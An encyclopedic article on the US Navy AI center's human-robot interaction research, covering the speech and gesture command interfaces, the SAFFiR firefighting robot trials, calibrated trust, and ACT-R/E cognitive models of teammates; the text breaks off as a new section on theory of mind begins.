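# Human-robot interaction and trust research at the US Navy's artificial intelligence center

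## The Navy's AI center and the jobs it wanted robots to do

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. The Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI), a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC, has worked on it since the 1990s. Its researchers first worked on robots that take spoken and gestured commands, then on robots that model how a teammate thinks. Later they studied how a robot can estimate its operator's trust and why people trust robots at all. They had naval jobs in mind, including controlling unmanned vehicles and fighting fires on ships.

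### The center and its people

The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) created the center in 1981, expecting artificial intelligence to matter for autonomous machines and for systems built around their users. Its interests extended beyond robots. The laboratory's *A Timeline of NRL's Autonomous Systems Research* (2011) lists a 1986 program that read and summarized Navy casualty report messages, and dates the first interface combining speech and arm gestures for robots to 1998.

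The center belongs to NRL's Information Technology Division. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence* page divides it into four sections:

- Adaptive Systems, which works on machine learning, autonomous vehicles and mobile robots
- Intelligent Systems, which works on cognitive science, human-robot interaction and the prediction of human error
- Interactive Systems, which builds interfaces that link spoken language to gestures and touch screens
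- Perceptual Systems, which works on cameras and other sensors, and on software that interprets a scene.

Research on people and robots fits most naturally in the Intelligent Systems and Interactive Systems sections, but scientists from different sections share projects. The work on a robot's estimate of its operator's trust, for example, drew on the Adaptive Systems section.

Alan Schultz, a computer scientist who set up NRL's robotics laboratory, was directing the center by about 2006 and still held the post in 2014. Dennis Perzanowski, a computational linguist, worked on the speech and gesture interface. Greg Trafton, who studies human reasoning and builds models of it for robots, leads the Intelligent Systems Section. The *Team* page of the George Mason University robot laboratory he co-founded still listed him in that role in September 2026. Laura Hiatt, a computer scientist who works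 on robots as teammates, leads the Adaptive Systems Section. David Aha ran Adaptive Systems from 2007 to 2019 and then became the center's director, according to his Lehigh University biography. He was still director when he spoke to the military communications association AFCEA for its *Data at the Edge*.

### Supervisors instead of drivers

Around 2006, in AFCEA's *Developing Reasoning Robots for Today and Tomorrow*, Schultz said that unmanned vehicles took too many people to operate. One unmanned aircraft might need three full-time staff, two of them so busy operating it that the third could only assist them. As the number of vehicles grew, the military would have to find more people or make the machines easier to use. Schultz wanted control to be "more like the soldier being a supervisor than a robot operator". He also said that no robot would release a weapon without a human taking responsibility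 for it.

A driver steers continuously and sees each mistake as it happens, while a supervisor hands over a task, turns to something else and checks back. Supervising saves labor only if the vehicle can operate without help between checks and the supervisor can judge when to look.

In 2006, NRL researchers produced a tablet computer interface that let one person sketch a rough map of a scene and direct a team of robots across it, without needing a precise map. The robots' intended jobs were surveillance, reconnaissance, damage assessment, and search and rescue. Operators still have work to do when vehicles steer themselves, and with enough vehicles the supervisor becomes the bottleneck. By 2011, NRL had also built a model that predicts when a person supervising several vehicles has reached the limit of what they can handle, so that the system can call attention to critical events.

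The other reason to send a robot was danger. With snipers in mind, the same researchers worked out where a person might hide and tested the idea on a robot that played hide-and-seek. Aha has listed disaster relief among the uses for software that lets a machine reorder its own goals. In most of these cases, a naval job motivated the research, but the research stayed in the laboratory or in simulation. AFCEA described most of NRL's artificial intelligence projects as basic or applied research, and said that some programs were going to the fleet at the time while others were 10 to 20 years away. In its mission statement, on the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)* page, the center promises "demonstration projects and deployable prototypes", which are not yet equipment that sailors use.

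### SAFFiR, the firefighting robot

The Navy also developed a robot specifically for firefighting. Defense One's *The Navy Has a Fire Fighting Robot* (2015) noted that fires at sea happen far from outside help, often in enclosed spaces that fill quickly with smoke. NRL had already tried building firefighting systems into the ship so that damage control would need fewer people. Between 1998 and 2001, its engineers demonstrated valves that sense a break in the fire main and open or close by themselves, along with early fire detection, water mist and smoke ejection. A later program, Damage Control Technologies for the Twenty-First Century (DC-21), added humanoid robots that could go to the fire.

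The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the Navy, began work on the Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot, or SAFFiR, in 2011. The robot has a human shape so that it can move around a ship. Dennis Hong, an engineer who helped develop it at Virginia Tech, said in Fire Apparatus Magazine's *U.S. Navy Improves Robotic Firefighter to Fight Shipboard Fires at Sea* that narrow hallways, right-angle turns and ladders make a ship impossible to navigate on wheels or tank treads. *NRL Designs Robot for Shipboard Firefighting* (McKinney, 2012) gives a second reason for the shape, which is that a humanoid might later take on other Navy and Marine Corps work.

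Parry (2014), in *NRL Autonomy Lab Hosts Shipboard Fire Robotics Consortium*, described how the work on SAFFiR was divided. ONR directed and paid for the project, and NRL's Chemistry Division led it. Virginia Tech developed the robot's body and fire-hardened materials for it. The University of Pennsylvania wrote the software for perception and navigation. NCARAI was responsible for the software that would let the robot work beside naval firefighters as a teammate, which consisted of the means of communicating with them and computer models of human reasoning.

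NCARAI developed its share on different robots, Octavia and Lucas, which have human-like faces and can raise an eyebrow at a confusing order. They ask for clarification when given a wrong instruction, according to Defense Media Network's *Shipboard Firefighting Robots Being Developed*. In April 2012, KPBS's *New Robots Could Put Out Deadly Fires on Navy Ships (Video)* carried a video NRL had released of Octavia taking directions at a fire. According to a description of the video in Patexia's *Firefighting robot created by Naval Research Laboratory*, the robot identifies its human partner by speech and sight. The partner tells it roughly where the fire is before it enters the compartment, and it then pinpoints the fire with two infrared cameras. The description calls Octavia a research platform for testing software, with lessons that would carry over to robots on ships. The video demonstrates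 the kind of exchange the center wanted, but one filmed run cannot show how often the exchange would succeed or how it would go with a sailor unfamiliar with the robot.

NRL also built a place to try such things, the Laboratory for Autonomous Systems Research (LASR), which opened in 2012. Schultz was its first director and kept his post at NCARAI. Bowie (2010), in *Schultz Named as First Director of Autonomous Systems Research Laboratory*, put the expected cost at about $17.7 million. The plans included a desert hall with a sand pit and rock walls, a coastal hall with a sloping pool, a greenhouse with a jungle stream, and a large open bay with cameras to track people and vehicles. Schultz saw the building as a middle step between computer simulation, which leaves out much of the physical world, and field trials, which cost too much to repeat often.

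NRL's researchers demonstrated their interaction software and cognitive models there in 2013. In early 2014 the university teams demonstrated variants of SAFFiR walking over natural and man-made ground and coping with a simulated ship's pitch and roll. They also demonstrated a search for an open flame, and "artificial muscle" for opening a water valve, carrying a hose and working a nozzle. John Farley, of NRL's Chemistry Division, said the team would next integrate NRL's interaction technology with SAFFiR.

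Farley also raised a difficulty with that plan. Human firefighters communicate partly by touch in dark, smoky and noisy compartments. Smoke can hide hand signals and noise can drown out spoken orders, so a robot that relies on speech and gesture may lose contact with its team when the fire is at its worst. According to Defense Media Network, the center replied that a robot that understands both speech and gesture has a better chance of working out what a person means. That helps when one of them fails, but not much when both do.

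### What happened on the Shadwell

The full trial took place from November 3 to 5, 2014, more than a year later than McKinney had announced, on the ex-USS *Shadwell*, a decommissioned ship at Mobile, Alabama, where NRL lights real fires for research. Robohub's *Virginia Tech students demo firefighting humanoid robot on US Navy ship* recounts that SAFFiR had to walk along a narrow, low hallway toward a sailor, stop, turn and find the source of heat behind a door. Once the door was open, it had to take a hose and spray the flames, without falling at any point. It succeeded. The Office of Naval Research's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015) adds that the robot crossed uneven floors, identified overheated equipment with thermal imaging and extinguished a small fire.

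This was a real achievement for a two-legged machine in 2014, but it fell well short of the 2012 plan. One difference was the robot's power cable, mentioned in a photograph caption in gCaptain's *Scientists Unveil Shipboard Firefighting Robot*.

| | The plan in 2012 (McKinney) | The trial in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The robot moves through the ship and makes decisions on its own | An operator watched through a video camera and chose motions for the robot (Fire Apparatus Magazine) |
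| Orders | The robot follows the team leader's attention, pointing and hand signals, and possibly speech | Researchers gave instructions from a computer console (Office of Naval Research) |
| Power | A battery lasts for 30 minutes of firefighting | A tether supplied the power (gCaptain) |
| Fire | The robot handles fire suppressors and throws extinguishing grenades | The robot sprayed a small fire from the doorway, with no fire-hardening (Fire Apparatus Magazine) |
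| Sea | The robot keeps its balance in sea conditions | The test ship lay moored at Mobile (Parry) |

Brian Lattimer, who led the Virginia Tech work, gave somewhat different accounts of how much SAFFiR did alone. In ONR's announcement, he said that the robot could do autonomous tasks while a person stayed in the loop to intervene. He later told Fire Apparatus Magazine that the operator had guided it from motion to motion, and that his team had since taught it to recognize a fire, judge its distance and aim the hose by itself. The later account is more specific and suggests that the robot made few, if any, independent decisions on the ship.

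The second row of the table matters most for NCARAI. The sailor in the hallway was there for the robot to approach, while its orders came from the console. The trial tested the robot's legs, sensors and hands, but it seems to have left the center's own contribution, a robot that takes direction from the firefighter next to it, untested on a ship.

Virginia Tech then built a new version and renamed the project SEADOG, for Shipboard Evaluation Android with Dynamic Operator Guidance. The engineers doubled the torque of the knees so the robot could climb stairs and ladders. ONR asked for up to three hours of battery life. The list of jobs grew to include maintenance and watch duties. Thomas McKenna, the ONR program officer, still called it a research project and named a better human-robot interface as one thing to pursue.

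By October 2021, the U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot (SAFFIR)* page reported that ONR was applying what it had learned to two newer prototypes, NADIA, with the Florida research institute IHMC, and DRACO, with the University of Texas and the company Apptronik. The Navy expected both to be ready for experiments within a year. Although SAFFiR had a clear aim and several demonstrations, no Navy ship is known to have carried it or either successor as working equipment.

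### Trust, and the right amount of it

Schultz told Defense Media Network that a robot "needs to understand and instill trust in its human team members". Trust, in this research, is a person's willingness to depend on a robot when the outcome is uncertain and failure would have consequences. A person shows that trust by handing over a job. In *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, an IHMC paper that ONR partly funded, Atkinson and Clark (2013) describe trust as based on beliefs about the other party, the task and the situation. When those beliefs change, the person may take the job back.

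A crew needs calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Suppose a robot with a working infrared camera reports heat behind a door, but the team leader trusts it too little and has sailors search the passage by hand. The crew loses the robot's help while the fire grows. Now suppose heat has damaged the camera and the robot reports the compartment clear. A leader who trusts it too much believes the report and sends people in. No fixed level of trust would have been right in both cases.

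Whether a crew should trust a robot depends as much on the task as on the state of the machine. After the *Shadwell* trial, a crew would have had some grounds for trusting SAFFiR with a hose at a doorway, but none for sending it into the burning compartment, since nobody had yet protected it against fire.

This makes "instilling" trust riskier than it sounds. Trafton argued that people respond to facial expressions, and that a robot with a calm face can help keep a crisis under control. That may be true, but a robot with a broken camera can look as calm as one with a working camera unless the designers tie its expression to its actual condition. Atkinson and Clark want robots to give honest signals of their internal state, in terms that people use when they judge whether to rely on someone. They call trust-inducing behavior without such signals "dangerous and deceptive puppetry".

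In the researchers' own informal interviews, for example, astronauts who had dealt with Robonaut, NASA's humanoid assistant, said that safety and predictability were the key to trusting it. But the robot's developers said that dressing it in a spacesuit had turned the astronauts' distrust into trust.

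## Commanding robots by speech and gesture, from the 1990s to 2004

NCARAI researchers worked on spoken commands for military simulations before they worked on them for robots. Around 1988 they began developing Nautilus, a program that analyzes the grammar and meaning of English sentences. Over the next decade they connected it to several simulations and then to a pair of mobile robots.

In *Toward Multimodal Human-Robot Cooperation and Collaboration* (2004), Perzanowski, Brock and colleagues described two benefits they expected from letting people talk and gesture to a machine as they do to each other. People would have less to learn at the start, and in regular use they could think about the task instead of the controls. The second benefit would matter most to someone supervising several vehicles at once.

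The researchers did not think people should talk to every machine. In *Two Ingredients for My Dinner with R2D2*, Perzanowski, Schultz and colleagues (2000) pointed out that people don't expect to converse with a machine when they use a keyboard. But once a machine accepts speech, people will probably talk to it as if it were at least somewhat human, so it has to handle the way they really speak, including sentence fragments, false starts and pronouns.

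### Spoken orders for simulated aircraft and tanks

*Natural Language in Four Spatial Interfaces* (Wauchope, Everett and colleagues, 1997) described three simulations and one robot controller that used Nautilus. The earliest, Eucalyptus, was a spoken interface to a simulated system for directing fighter aircraft. A user could say "this fighter" while clicking on the radar screen, and the program used the words to pick one object from those near the click. If the user said "Move fighter 1" without a destination, the program opened the window that a mouse user would have seen, with the fighter already filled in, and waited for the user to complete the command.

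In *Two Multimodal Interfaces to Military Simulations*, Wauchope (1997) explained that the spoken interface had no functions that the mouse interface lacked, so any comparison between them would be about wording and convenience. Wauchope reported no such comparison. The group chose conversational language because they wanted to study it, and Wauchope did not claim that people prefer it when they talk to a machine.

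Another interface, InterLACE, used a map of central Germany with more than 12,000 towns, rivers, roads and other objects. Users could ask about the map or order a simulated tank along a road. In a study with new users, 44 of 822 typed inputs contained a spelling or grammar mistake. Nautilus failed to interpret 23 of the other 778, or 3%.

Speech was much harder to handle than typing. The speech recognizer, which turned sound into words before Nautilus analyzed them, limited what a person could say more than the language analysis did. It could accept only sentences that fitted a grammar written in advance. When the developers of Eucalyptus added relative clauses to that grammar, the number of possible sentences grew so quickly that recognition became unacceptably poor. The speech version of InterLACE had a vocabulary of just 160 words. Fifty of these were German place names, which had to be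 included because the recognizer could not handle unfamiliar names.

The robot controller, InterROB, had the smallest range of the four. Its 66-word vocabulary allowed about 11,000 sentences, compared with about 100 million for Eucalyptus. It took commands but could not answer questions. The robots recognized two gestures: hands held apart to show a distance, and a wave to the left or right to show a direction. NRL's timeline dates its first robot interface of this kind to 1998, but Wauchope and colleagues described one in 1997.

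### How a robot followed "Go to the door over there"

By 2001, the researchers had a fuller system running on two kinds of wheeled research robot. Perzanowski, Schultz and colleagues described it in *Building a Multimodal Human–Robot Interface*. A multimodal interface combines several kinds of input, in this case speech, arm gestures and the touch screen of a handheld computer.

Suppose that a user with a wireless headset says "Go to the door over there" and traces a line in the air toward a door. ViaVoice, a commercial speech recognizer from IBM, turns the sound into text. Nautilus then parses the text, which means that it works out the sentence's grammatical structure, and produces a form with these parts:

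- the type of sentence, a command
- the verb, "go", which belongs to a class of verbs that can take a gesture
- the agent, "you", meaning the robot
- the location, "door", which belongs to the class of objects
- the goal, "there", which a gesture has to supply
- a 0, which marks the command as unfinished.

Meanwhile, the robot tracks the user's hands. A laser rangefinder projects a flat sheet of light 30 inches (76 centimeters) above the floor. A camera with a filter tuned to the laser records where the light strikes something. The camera sits at a fixed angle to the laser, so the robot can calculate the distance to each lit point by triangulation.

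The software groups the bright points into clusters and treats a cluster much closer than the background as a hand. It joins the hand's positions over several camera frames into a path and checks whether the path matches a known gesture. If so, it stores the gesture until a spoken command requires one. The method is simple, but it covers only a thin slice of the room, so the robot would have missed a pointing hand well above or below the sheet of light.

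Users could also point with the handheld computer, which showed a map that the robot had built from its own sensors. They could tap a place on the map while saying "Go over there", or choose a command from the handheld's menu and point at the real location by hand. The interface was meant to let people mix these methods freely and to combine their inputs.

The job of fitting them together fell largely to a component that the researchers called the appropriateness/need filter. It checks whether the sentence needs a gesture and, if so, whether the user has made a suitable one. In the example, "there" means nothing without a gesture. The user has traced a line, so the filter passes the command on and the robot moves. When something is missing or wrong, the robot's response depends on the problem:

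| What the system receives | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "Go over there" without a gesture | It replies that "you told me to go somewhere, but you didn't tell me where", and asks what the user wants |
| "Stop" with waving arms | It stops and ignores the gesture, which adds nothing to the order |
| A gesture that does not suit the command | It replies "that gesture makes no sense with that command" |
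| An order to go to a door, with a gesture toward a place that has none | It replies "There is no door over there" |
| A plausible sentence that the recognizer is unsure about | It repeats the sentence and asks whether the user said it |
| An incomplete sentence, such as "Go to the" | It replies "What?" |

The researchers modeled these replies on how people respond. A listener who catches half a sentence says "What?" and waits rather than repeating the half as if it were complete. By 2004 the researchers had shortened the robot's response for a missing gesture to "Where?"

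The replies deal only with problems that the software can detect. If the recognizer mistakes one valid command for another with high confidence, and the user's gesture suits both, the command passes every check and the robot does the wrong thing. A user standing nearby would notice, but one who had turned to another task might not.

### Picking up an interrupted job

The 0 at the end of the form marks the action as incomplete, and the system changes it to a 1 when the robot finishes. Nautilus's output, together with any gesture, goes into a list of what the researchers called context predicates. Each entry records a verb, its arguments, the robot the user addressed, and whether the action is complete. When the conversation moves to another subject, the system clears out entries that are repetitive or out of date.

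If someone interrupts a robot while it is exploring part of a room, the unfinished task stays on the list. The user can later tell the robot to continue, or tell a second robot to continue from where the first one stopped, without remembering what the task was.

Finished entries can also help a robot interpret what a user says. In an example from Perzanowski and colleagues in 2000, a robot opens a door on its way to deliver a letter and leaves it open. When the user says "You left the door open", the robot should work out from its past actions which door the user means, instead of shutting the closest one.

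The 2001 system handled teams in a similar way. Every robot processed every command, but acted only on commands that named it or addressed all the robots. "Coyote, go to the door" moved the robot called Coyote, while "Robots, go to the door" moved them all. The researchers had the other robots process the command so that they would have the background they needed to join in later, like a person who has been listening to a group conversation.

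Perzanowski and colleagues also described how robots might divide up unfinished jobs without waiting for an order. A robot would earn points for completing a goal and might lose points for failing, but would lose none if a person had interrupted it. When two robots knew of the same goal, the closer one would earn points for reaching it, and the farther one would lose points for trying. This was more a design than a demonstrated ability, since they acknowledged that their robots did not yet interact directly with each other except to avoid collisions.

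### Turning sensor readings into phrases

To hold a conversation, a robot had to describe its surroundings as well as take orders. Its sensors produced distances, angles and coordinates, which people rarely use when they talk about a room. NCARAI worked on this problem with Marjorie Skubic and Samuel Blisard of the University of Missouri. *Spatial language for human-robot dialogs* (Skubic, Perzanowski and colleagues, 2004) presents the joint work.

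The robot used its sensors to map the objects around it. The spatial language software then worked out where each object lay relative to the robot and chose an English phrase for it. When asked what it could see, the robot might report two objects, one "directly in front of me" and the other in front but slightly to the right. A user who needed exact figures could still call them up on a screen.

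The user could also name the objects. The robot could detect that something stood in front of it, but a person had to tell it that object 1 was a pillar and object 3 was a table. The robot could then follow the command "Go between the pillar and the table." This division of labor was sensible for a robot with limited vision, but someone had to label the objects in each new place before people could easily talk with the robot about it.

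Phrases such as "to the left" are ambiguous because they don't specify whose left. The interface normally interpreted "turn left" as the robot's left, because people giving orders usually adopt the listener's point of view. Users who meant their own left could say "Turn to my left". Harder cases, in which a robot has to work out what a person can see, led to the center's later work on perspective-taking.

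The researchers moved the interface to several other robots, including NASA's Robonaut, which a person could then tell to "pick up the wrench over there". *Collaborating with Humanoid Robots in Space* (Sofge, Bugajska and colleagues, 2005) explained that speech and gesture suited work in space because an astronaut in a bulky spacesuit might find a handheld computer cumbersome.

At an artificial intelligence conference in San Jose, a robot receptionist named GRACE answered questions about talks and local restaurants. When a visitor wanted an escort, GRACE passed the request to another robot, George, which led the way.

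The same basic design served all these robots, which suggests that its parts were reasonably general. But programmers had to adapt it to each new robot by hand, adding or removing vocabulary for the new setting and then connecting each type of command to the robot's functions.

### Five people search for a sign

These demonstrations showed that the interface could work. To learn how people would use it, Perzanowski, Brock and colleagues (2003) ran a pilot study, a small trial before a larger one, which they reported in *Finding the FOO*. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person does some or all of the machine's work while the participant uses what appears to be a working system. This method lets researchers see how people talk to a robot before building software that can handle everything people say.

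Five participants each worked with a robot in another room to find a sign that read "FOO". The researchers told the participants that they were in charge, and that the robot would understand their words and gestures and recognize objects in the room. Participants spoke through a wireless microphone and listened through headphones. They pointed by touching a screen that showed the robot's live video next to a map of its surroundings. Touching the video left a red dot, and touching the map left a blue X.

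In 2004 Perzanowski and colleagues reported that a preliminary analysis of their data from human subjects "seems to indicate" that people found the interface natural, in a way that encouraged cooperation with the robot. They gave no figures and were still analyzing the data.

The pilot could not show much more than that. All five participants used speech and the touch screen, so the results cannot show whether another method, such as a joystick, would have worked better or worse. The robot was in a different room, so nobody pointed with an arm and the study did not use the laser tracking. Natural commands free a person's attention only if the robot understands them most of the time, since every "What?" brings the user's attention back to the interface. The pilot could not measure how often that would happen, because the hidden operator did some of the understanding.

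In 2001 the researchers wrote that users "seem to prefer" natural language with one of the pointing methods, but that they had not yet run the experiment they were designing to test this. The case for the interface therefore relied mainly on the plausible idea that people find it easy to talk to machines the way they talk to each other, and on the researchers' own impressions of people using it.

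### Noise, poor vision and later progress

In 2001, Perzanowski and colleagues named speech recognition and vision as the two main bottlenecks. They knew of no commercial recognizer that could cope with a noisy office, let alone a battlefield with gunfire and machinery. They proposed relying more on gestures. In a preliminary study, they had noticed that people in noisy places made larger gestures to make up for the words that others could not hear. They also planned to have the robots recognize agreed hand signals, like those Marines use during a maneuver.

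This remedy required better vision. The sheet of laser light could detect a line in the air or a gap between two hands, but not the shape of a hand signal. The researchers planned to replace it with a pair of cameras that could measure depth, and hoped to add object recognition. Even good cameras would not have solved the problem in a smoke-filled compartment.

Language processing has changed the most since then. For Nautilus, a developer had to define how each verb in a new setting behaved and write the code that connected it to the machine. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can interpret requests that no programmer listed in advance and turn them into commands for a robot's existing functions. Speech recognizers are trained on far more recorded speech and no longer need to limit a user to 66 words. But a robot still needs a gesture, a map or its own view of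 the scene to work out where "over there" is, and it still has to check that there is a door when it arrives.

Researchers are also still comparing ways to direct a robot. In *Walk along*, Zhang, Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) consider human oversight crucial even for robots that navigate on their own. They compared voice and gesture control of Spot, a four-legged robot, for efficiency and user preference. Participants stood still in one condition and walked freely beside the robot in the other. This is much closer to a proper test of preference than anything the NRL team had in 2001. However, the study treats voice and gesture as alternatives, while the NRL team argued that people do best when they can use both together.

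## Robots that model how their teammates think, from the mid-2000s

The speech and gesture interface could detect an incomplete order, but not a mistake by the person giving it. If a teammate forgot a change of plan and set off in the wrong direction, a robot built only to follow commands would not point out the error. It also could not work out that a person asking for a tool couldn't see everything the robot could. By 2004, Perzanowski and colleagues were connecting the interface to computer models of human thinking, and over the next decade these models became a main line of the center's research.

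Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues (2013) argued in *ACT-R/E* that most software for human-robot teams treated people as if they never made errors. Even highly trained people forget things, get tired and act unpredictably. The team makes more mistakes if the robot assumes the person is always right, but a robot that questions everything soon annoys people, who may learn to ignore it. The NRL group wanted a robot that could work out why a person had done something unexpected and then decide whether to say anything.

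### Seeing what the other person sees

The work grew out of building a robot to play hide-and-seek. Schultz (2007) recalled in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* that the project made the researchers realize how much people rely on perspective-taking, the ability to work out how a scene looks from someone else's position.

To find out how often teammates take one another's perspective, the researchers analyzed recordings of two astronauts and a ground controller practicing a space station assembly task in a NASA training tank. The speakers changed their frame of reference (the viewpoint or landmark that gives a word like "left" its meaning) in about half of the roughly 4,000 utterances. The ground controller changed it five times in a single sentence directing an astronaut to look under a rail. About a quarter of the time, speakers had to adopt someone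 else's perspective or make the other person adopt theirs.

Suppose an astronaut says "Pass me the wrench" to a robot that can see two wrenches, one of which is hidden from the astronaut. A human helper would usually pass the wrench they can both see. To do the same, the robot has to imagine the scene from the astronaut's position and rule out the hidden wrench. It can also use this reasoning to tell someone where a tool is when they can't find it.

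The researchers built two models that could handle the problem. One represented space in roughly the way people are thought to. The other used Polyscheme, a system that can simulate alternative versions of a situation. Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005) described it in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*. Schultz reported that a robot had solved problems like the one with the wrenches, but gave no success rate.

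### How ACT-R/E works

The group built most of its later models in a cognitive architecture, a computer model of general mental processes such as memory and attention. Researchers can run models of particular tasks inside it. Psychologists had long used one called ACT-R to explain the results of laboratory experiments. NRL's version, ACT-R/E, added the ability to perceive and act through a robot's body. Trafton and colleagues chose ACT-R because it reproduces human limitations as well as abilities.

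ACT-R stores facts, such as "the new orders are to patrol the west area", separately from rules, such as "if you have finished one area, go to the next one in your orders". A few small buffers hold the information the model is currently using, including its goal and visual input. The program compares its rules with the contents of the buffers, picks one rule that fits and carries it out. This changes the buffers, and the cycle starts again.

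Every fact has an activation value, which determines how quickly the model can recall it, or whether it can recall it at all. The standard equation for the base level of activation is:

B = ln(sum of t^-0.5)

Here t is the time in seconds since each use of the fact, and the sum covers all its uses. If a guard heard a change of orders 100 seconds ago and repeated it 10 seconds ago, the two uses contribute 0.100 and 0.316, so B is the natural logarithm of 0.416, or about -0.88. If the guard doesn't think about the change for another 900 seconds, B falls to about -2.74.

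Activation represents the logarithm of the odds that the model will need the fact. In this example, the odds drop from about 5:12 to about 1:15. If activation falls below the level needed for recall, the model forgets the orders, and a robot using the model to represent the guard has reason to remind the guard of them. Ten seconds after a reminder, B would rise to about -0.97.

The full calculation also includes random noise and a boost from the current context. For example, a sign pointing west might remind a person of the orders. Because of the noise, the model can only estimate how likely a person is to forget.

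Each rule has a similar value, called utility, which estimates how useful the rule will be. When several rules fit, the model usually uses the one with the highest utility, but noise occasionally causes it to use another. If the result earns a reward, the rules that led to it gain utility. The researcher who builds the model decides what counts as a reward.

ACT-R's original design suited experiments on a desktop computer. It could see only what was on a screen, and its simulated hands could use only a keyboard, mouse and joystick. NRL made several changes for robots:

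- A configural module represents the positions of landmarks, so that the model can locate itself and imagine other viewpoints.
- A manipulative module represents the shape, position and orientation of objects within reach. It can also represent which way a person's head is facing.
- A motor module contains an adjustable model of the robot's body and can move several parts at once.
- The vision module takes account of the robot's own movements when it tracks a moving object.

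NRL also linked perception to movement, so that seeing a coffee cup could help the model recall how to grasp it. Separate software processed the camera images and drove the motors. Trafton and colleagues did not recommend ACT-R/E for tasks that need the fastest or most accurate answer. For instance, people systematically underestimate their distance from landmarks, and a model of a person should reproduce that error, which a robot's navigation system should avoid.

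### Learning to follow a gaze and to hide

One ACT-R/E model learned to follow a person's gaze. At first it strongly favored a rule for looking at a random object and then back at its caregiver. It earned a reward if the caregiver happened to be looking at the same object. A second rule, for looking where the caregiver was looking, began with a low utility, and the model selected it only occasionally, because of noise. The second rule earned rewards more often, so the model gradually came to favor it.

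The researchers compared the model with an earlier experiment on infants aged 6 to 11 months. An experimenter looked at one of two toys, and the infants' head turns showed whether they followed the experimenter's gaze. Before training, only the 10- to 11-month-olds did so reliably. During training, whichever toy the experimenter looked at lit up and turned. Afterward, the 8- to 9-month-olds could also do so reliably.

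The model fitted these results closely, with an R² of .95, where 1 is a perfect match. But it had only six averages to match, for three age groups before and after training. The result shows that infants could learn to follow a gaze through rewards, but doesn't establish that they do. After its own training, NRL's robot could follow a person's gaze to objects in the room.

The researchers studied a girl aged three and a half playing hide-and-seek. Children of that age can't fully work out what another person sees, but can play the game reasonably well. Over 15 games, the girl progressed from covering her eyes in the open to hiding under a covered chair. She nearly always hid inside or under something, and hid behind something only once, when she used a door. The researchers concluded that children can learn simple rules about good hiding places without imagining the seeker's view.

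Their model reproduced the girl's hiding behavior perfectly, although results from one child are weak evidence for a theory about children. They then ran the model on Coyote, one of the wheeled robots from the earlier work on commands. Coyote learned from visitors' comments on its hiding places, and could use this knowledge to search for a person. The researchers counted a hiding place as successful if the visitor had to look in more than one place. About 60 visitors played or watched, but the researchers did no formal evaluation.

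### Interruptions and forgotten steps

The work on interruptions was closer to a sailor's job. According to the theory behind it, people create a memory of each step as they begin it. After an interruption, they find their place by recalling the most active of these memories, which is usually the latest. The memories fade with time, as in the equation above. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reported three experiments in which people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions, as the theory predicts.

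To build a model that a robot could use, the NRL researchers asked 39 people to memorize a story like a soap opera and retell it to a listener or a video camera. They interrupted half of the storytellers. Some of those who lost their place relied on the listener to remember it for them. Trafton, Jacobs and Harrison (2012) called this transactive memory in *Building and Verifying a Predictive Model of Interruption Resumption*. The model came within 3% of the number of times people needed help.

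The researchers then put a robot in the listener's place for 22 new participants. For 11 of them, the robot repeated the last thing they had said whenever the model predicted that they had forgotten it. The robot helped everyone who seemed to need it, with few false alarms, and participants rated it more natural and useful than a robot that offered no help. For the other 11, the model would have helped over 70% of those who needed it and nobody who didn't. With groups this small, a few people could account for the difference between 100% and 70%. Still, the new participants had an average age of 42, compared with 20 in the original experiment, so the model was not limited to the age group it was built on.

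In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) tried to catch mistakes before people made them. A postcompletion error happens when someone achieves the main goal of a task and forgets a final step, such as taking their card from a cash machine. In January 2005, a US track crew finished work without returning a switch to its normal position. The switch diverted a freight train carrying chlorine into a standing train, and nine people died.

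The prediction relied mainly on whether the person had looked at the button for the final step and how many times their eyes had come to rest on something since the previous step. After three such stops, the predicted chance of error was nearly 90% if they had not looked at the button and about 2% if they had. After eight stops, it rose to about a third even for someone who had looked, because the intention would have faded by then.

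Ratwani and Trafton checked the predictions on two computer tasks, one involving sea vessels and the other financial management. They then built a system that tracked eye movements live, and it predicted and prevented errors. A system like this needs a clear view of the person's eyes and a task with a known final step, but not a full model of the person's thinking.

### Two guards and two stations

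A robot can also use a model of its teammate to coordinate without talking. In Kennedy and Trafton's *Using Simulations to Model Shared Mental Models* (2007), a simulated human and robot patrolled the edge of a warehouse. When an alarm sounded, they had to occupy two guard stations as quickly as possible. If each went to the nearest station, they sometimes both arrived at the same one, and the robot had to turn around and go to the other.

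To avoid this, the robot simulated being in the human's position, used its own rules to predict which station the human would choose, and went to the other one. Because the robot reused its own knowledge, the programmers had to add only one new rule, to end the simulation. Over 25 simulated runs with each method, the team took an average of 3.28 fewer steps when the robot modeled its partner.

In *"Like-Me" Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics*, Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2009) also ran the model on a real robot and reported very similar behavior. They had to stop the robot from simulating a human who was simulating the robot, because the nested simulations could have continued forever.

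The saving depended on the simulated human always going to the nearest station, as the robot expected, and moving at the same speed as the robot. A real guard might choose a more distant station with a clearer route. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledged that the result would vary with the distance between the stations, and that communication could reduce the advantage. Saying "I'll take the north one" might achieve as much where the guards are free to speak, though teams on covert operations often are not.

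### Explaining an unexpected action

The warehouse robot assumed that its partner had the same information and would reason the same way. A more useful teammate would also recognize when someone had the wrong information. This requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, knows or intends.

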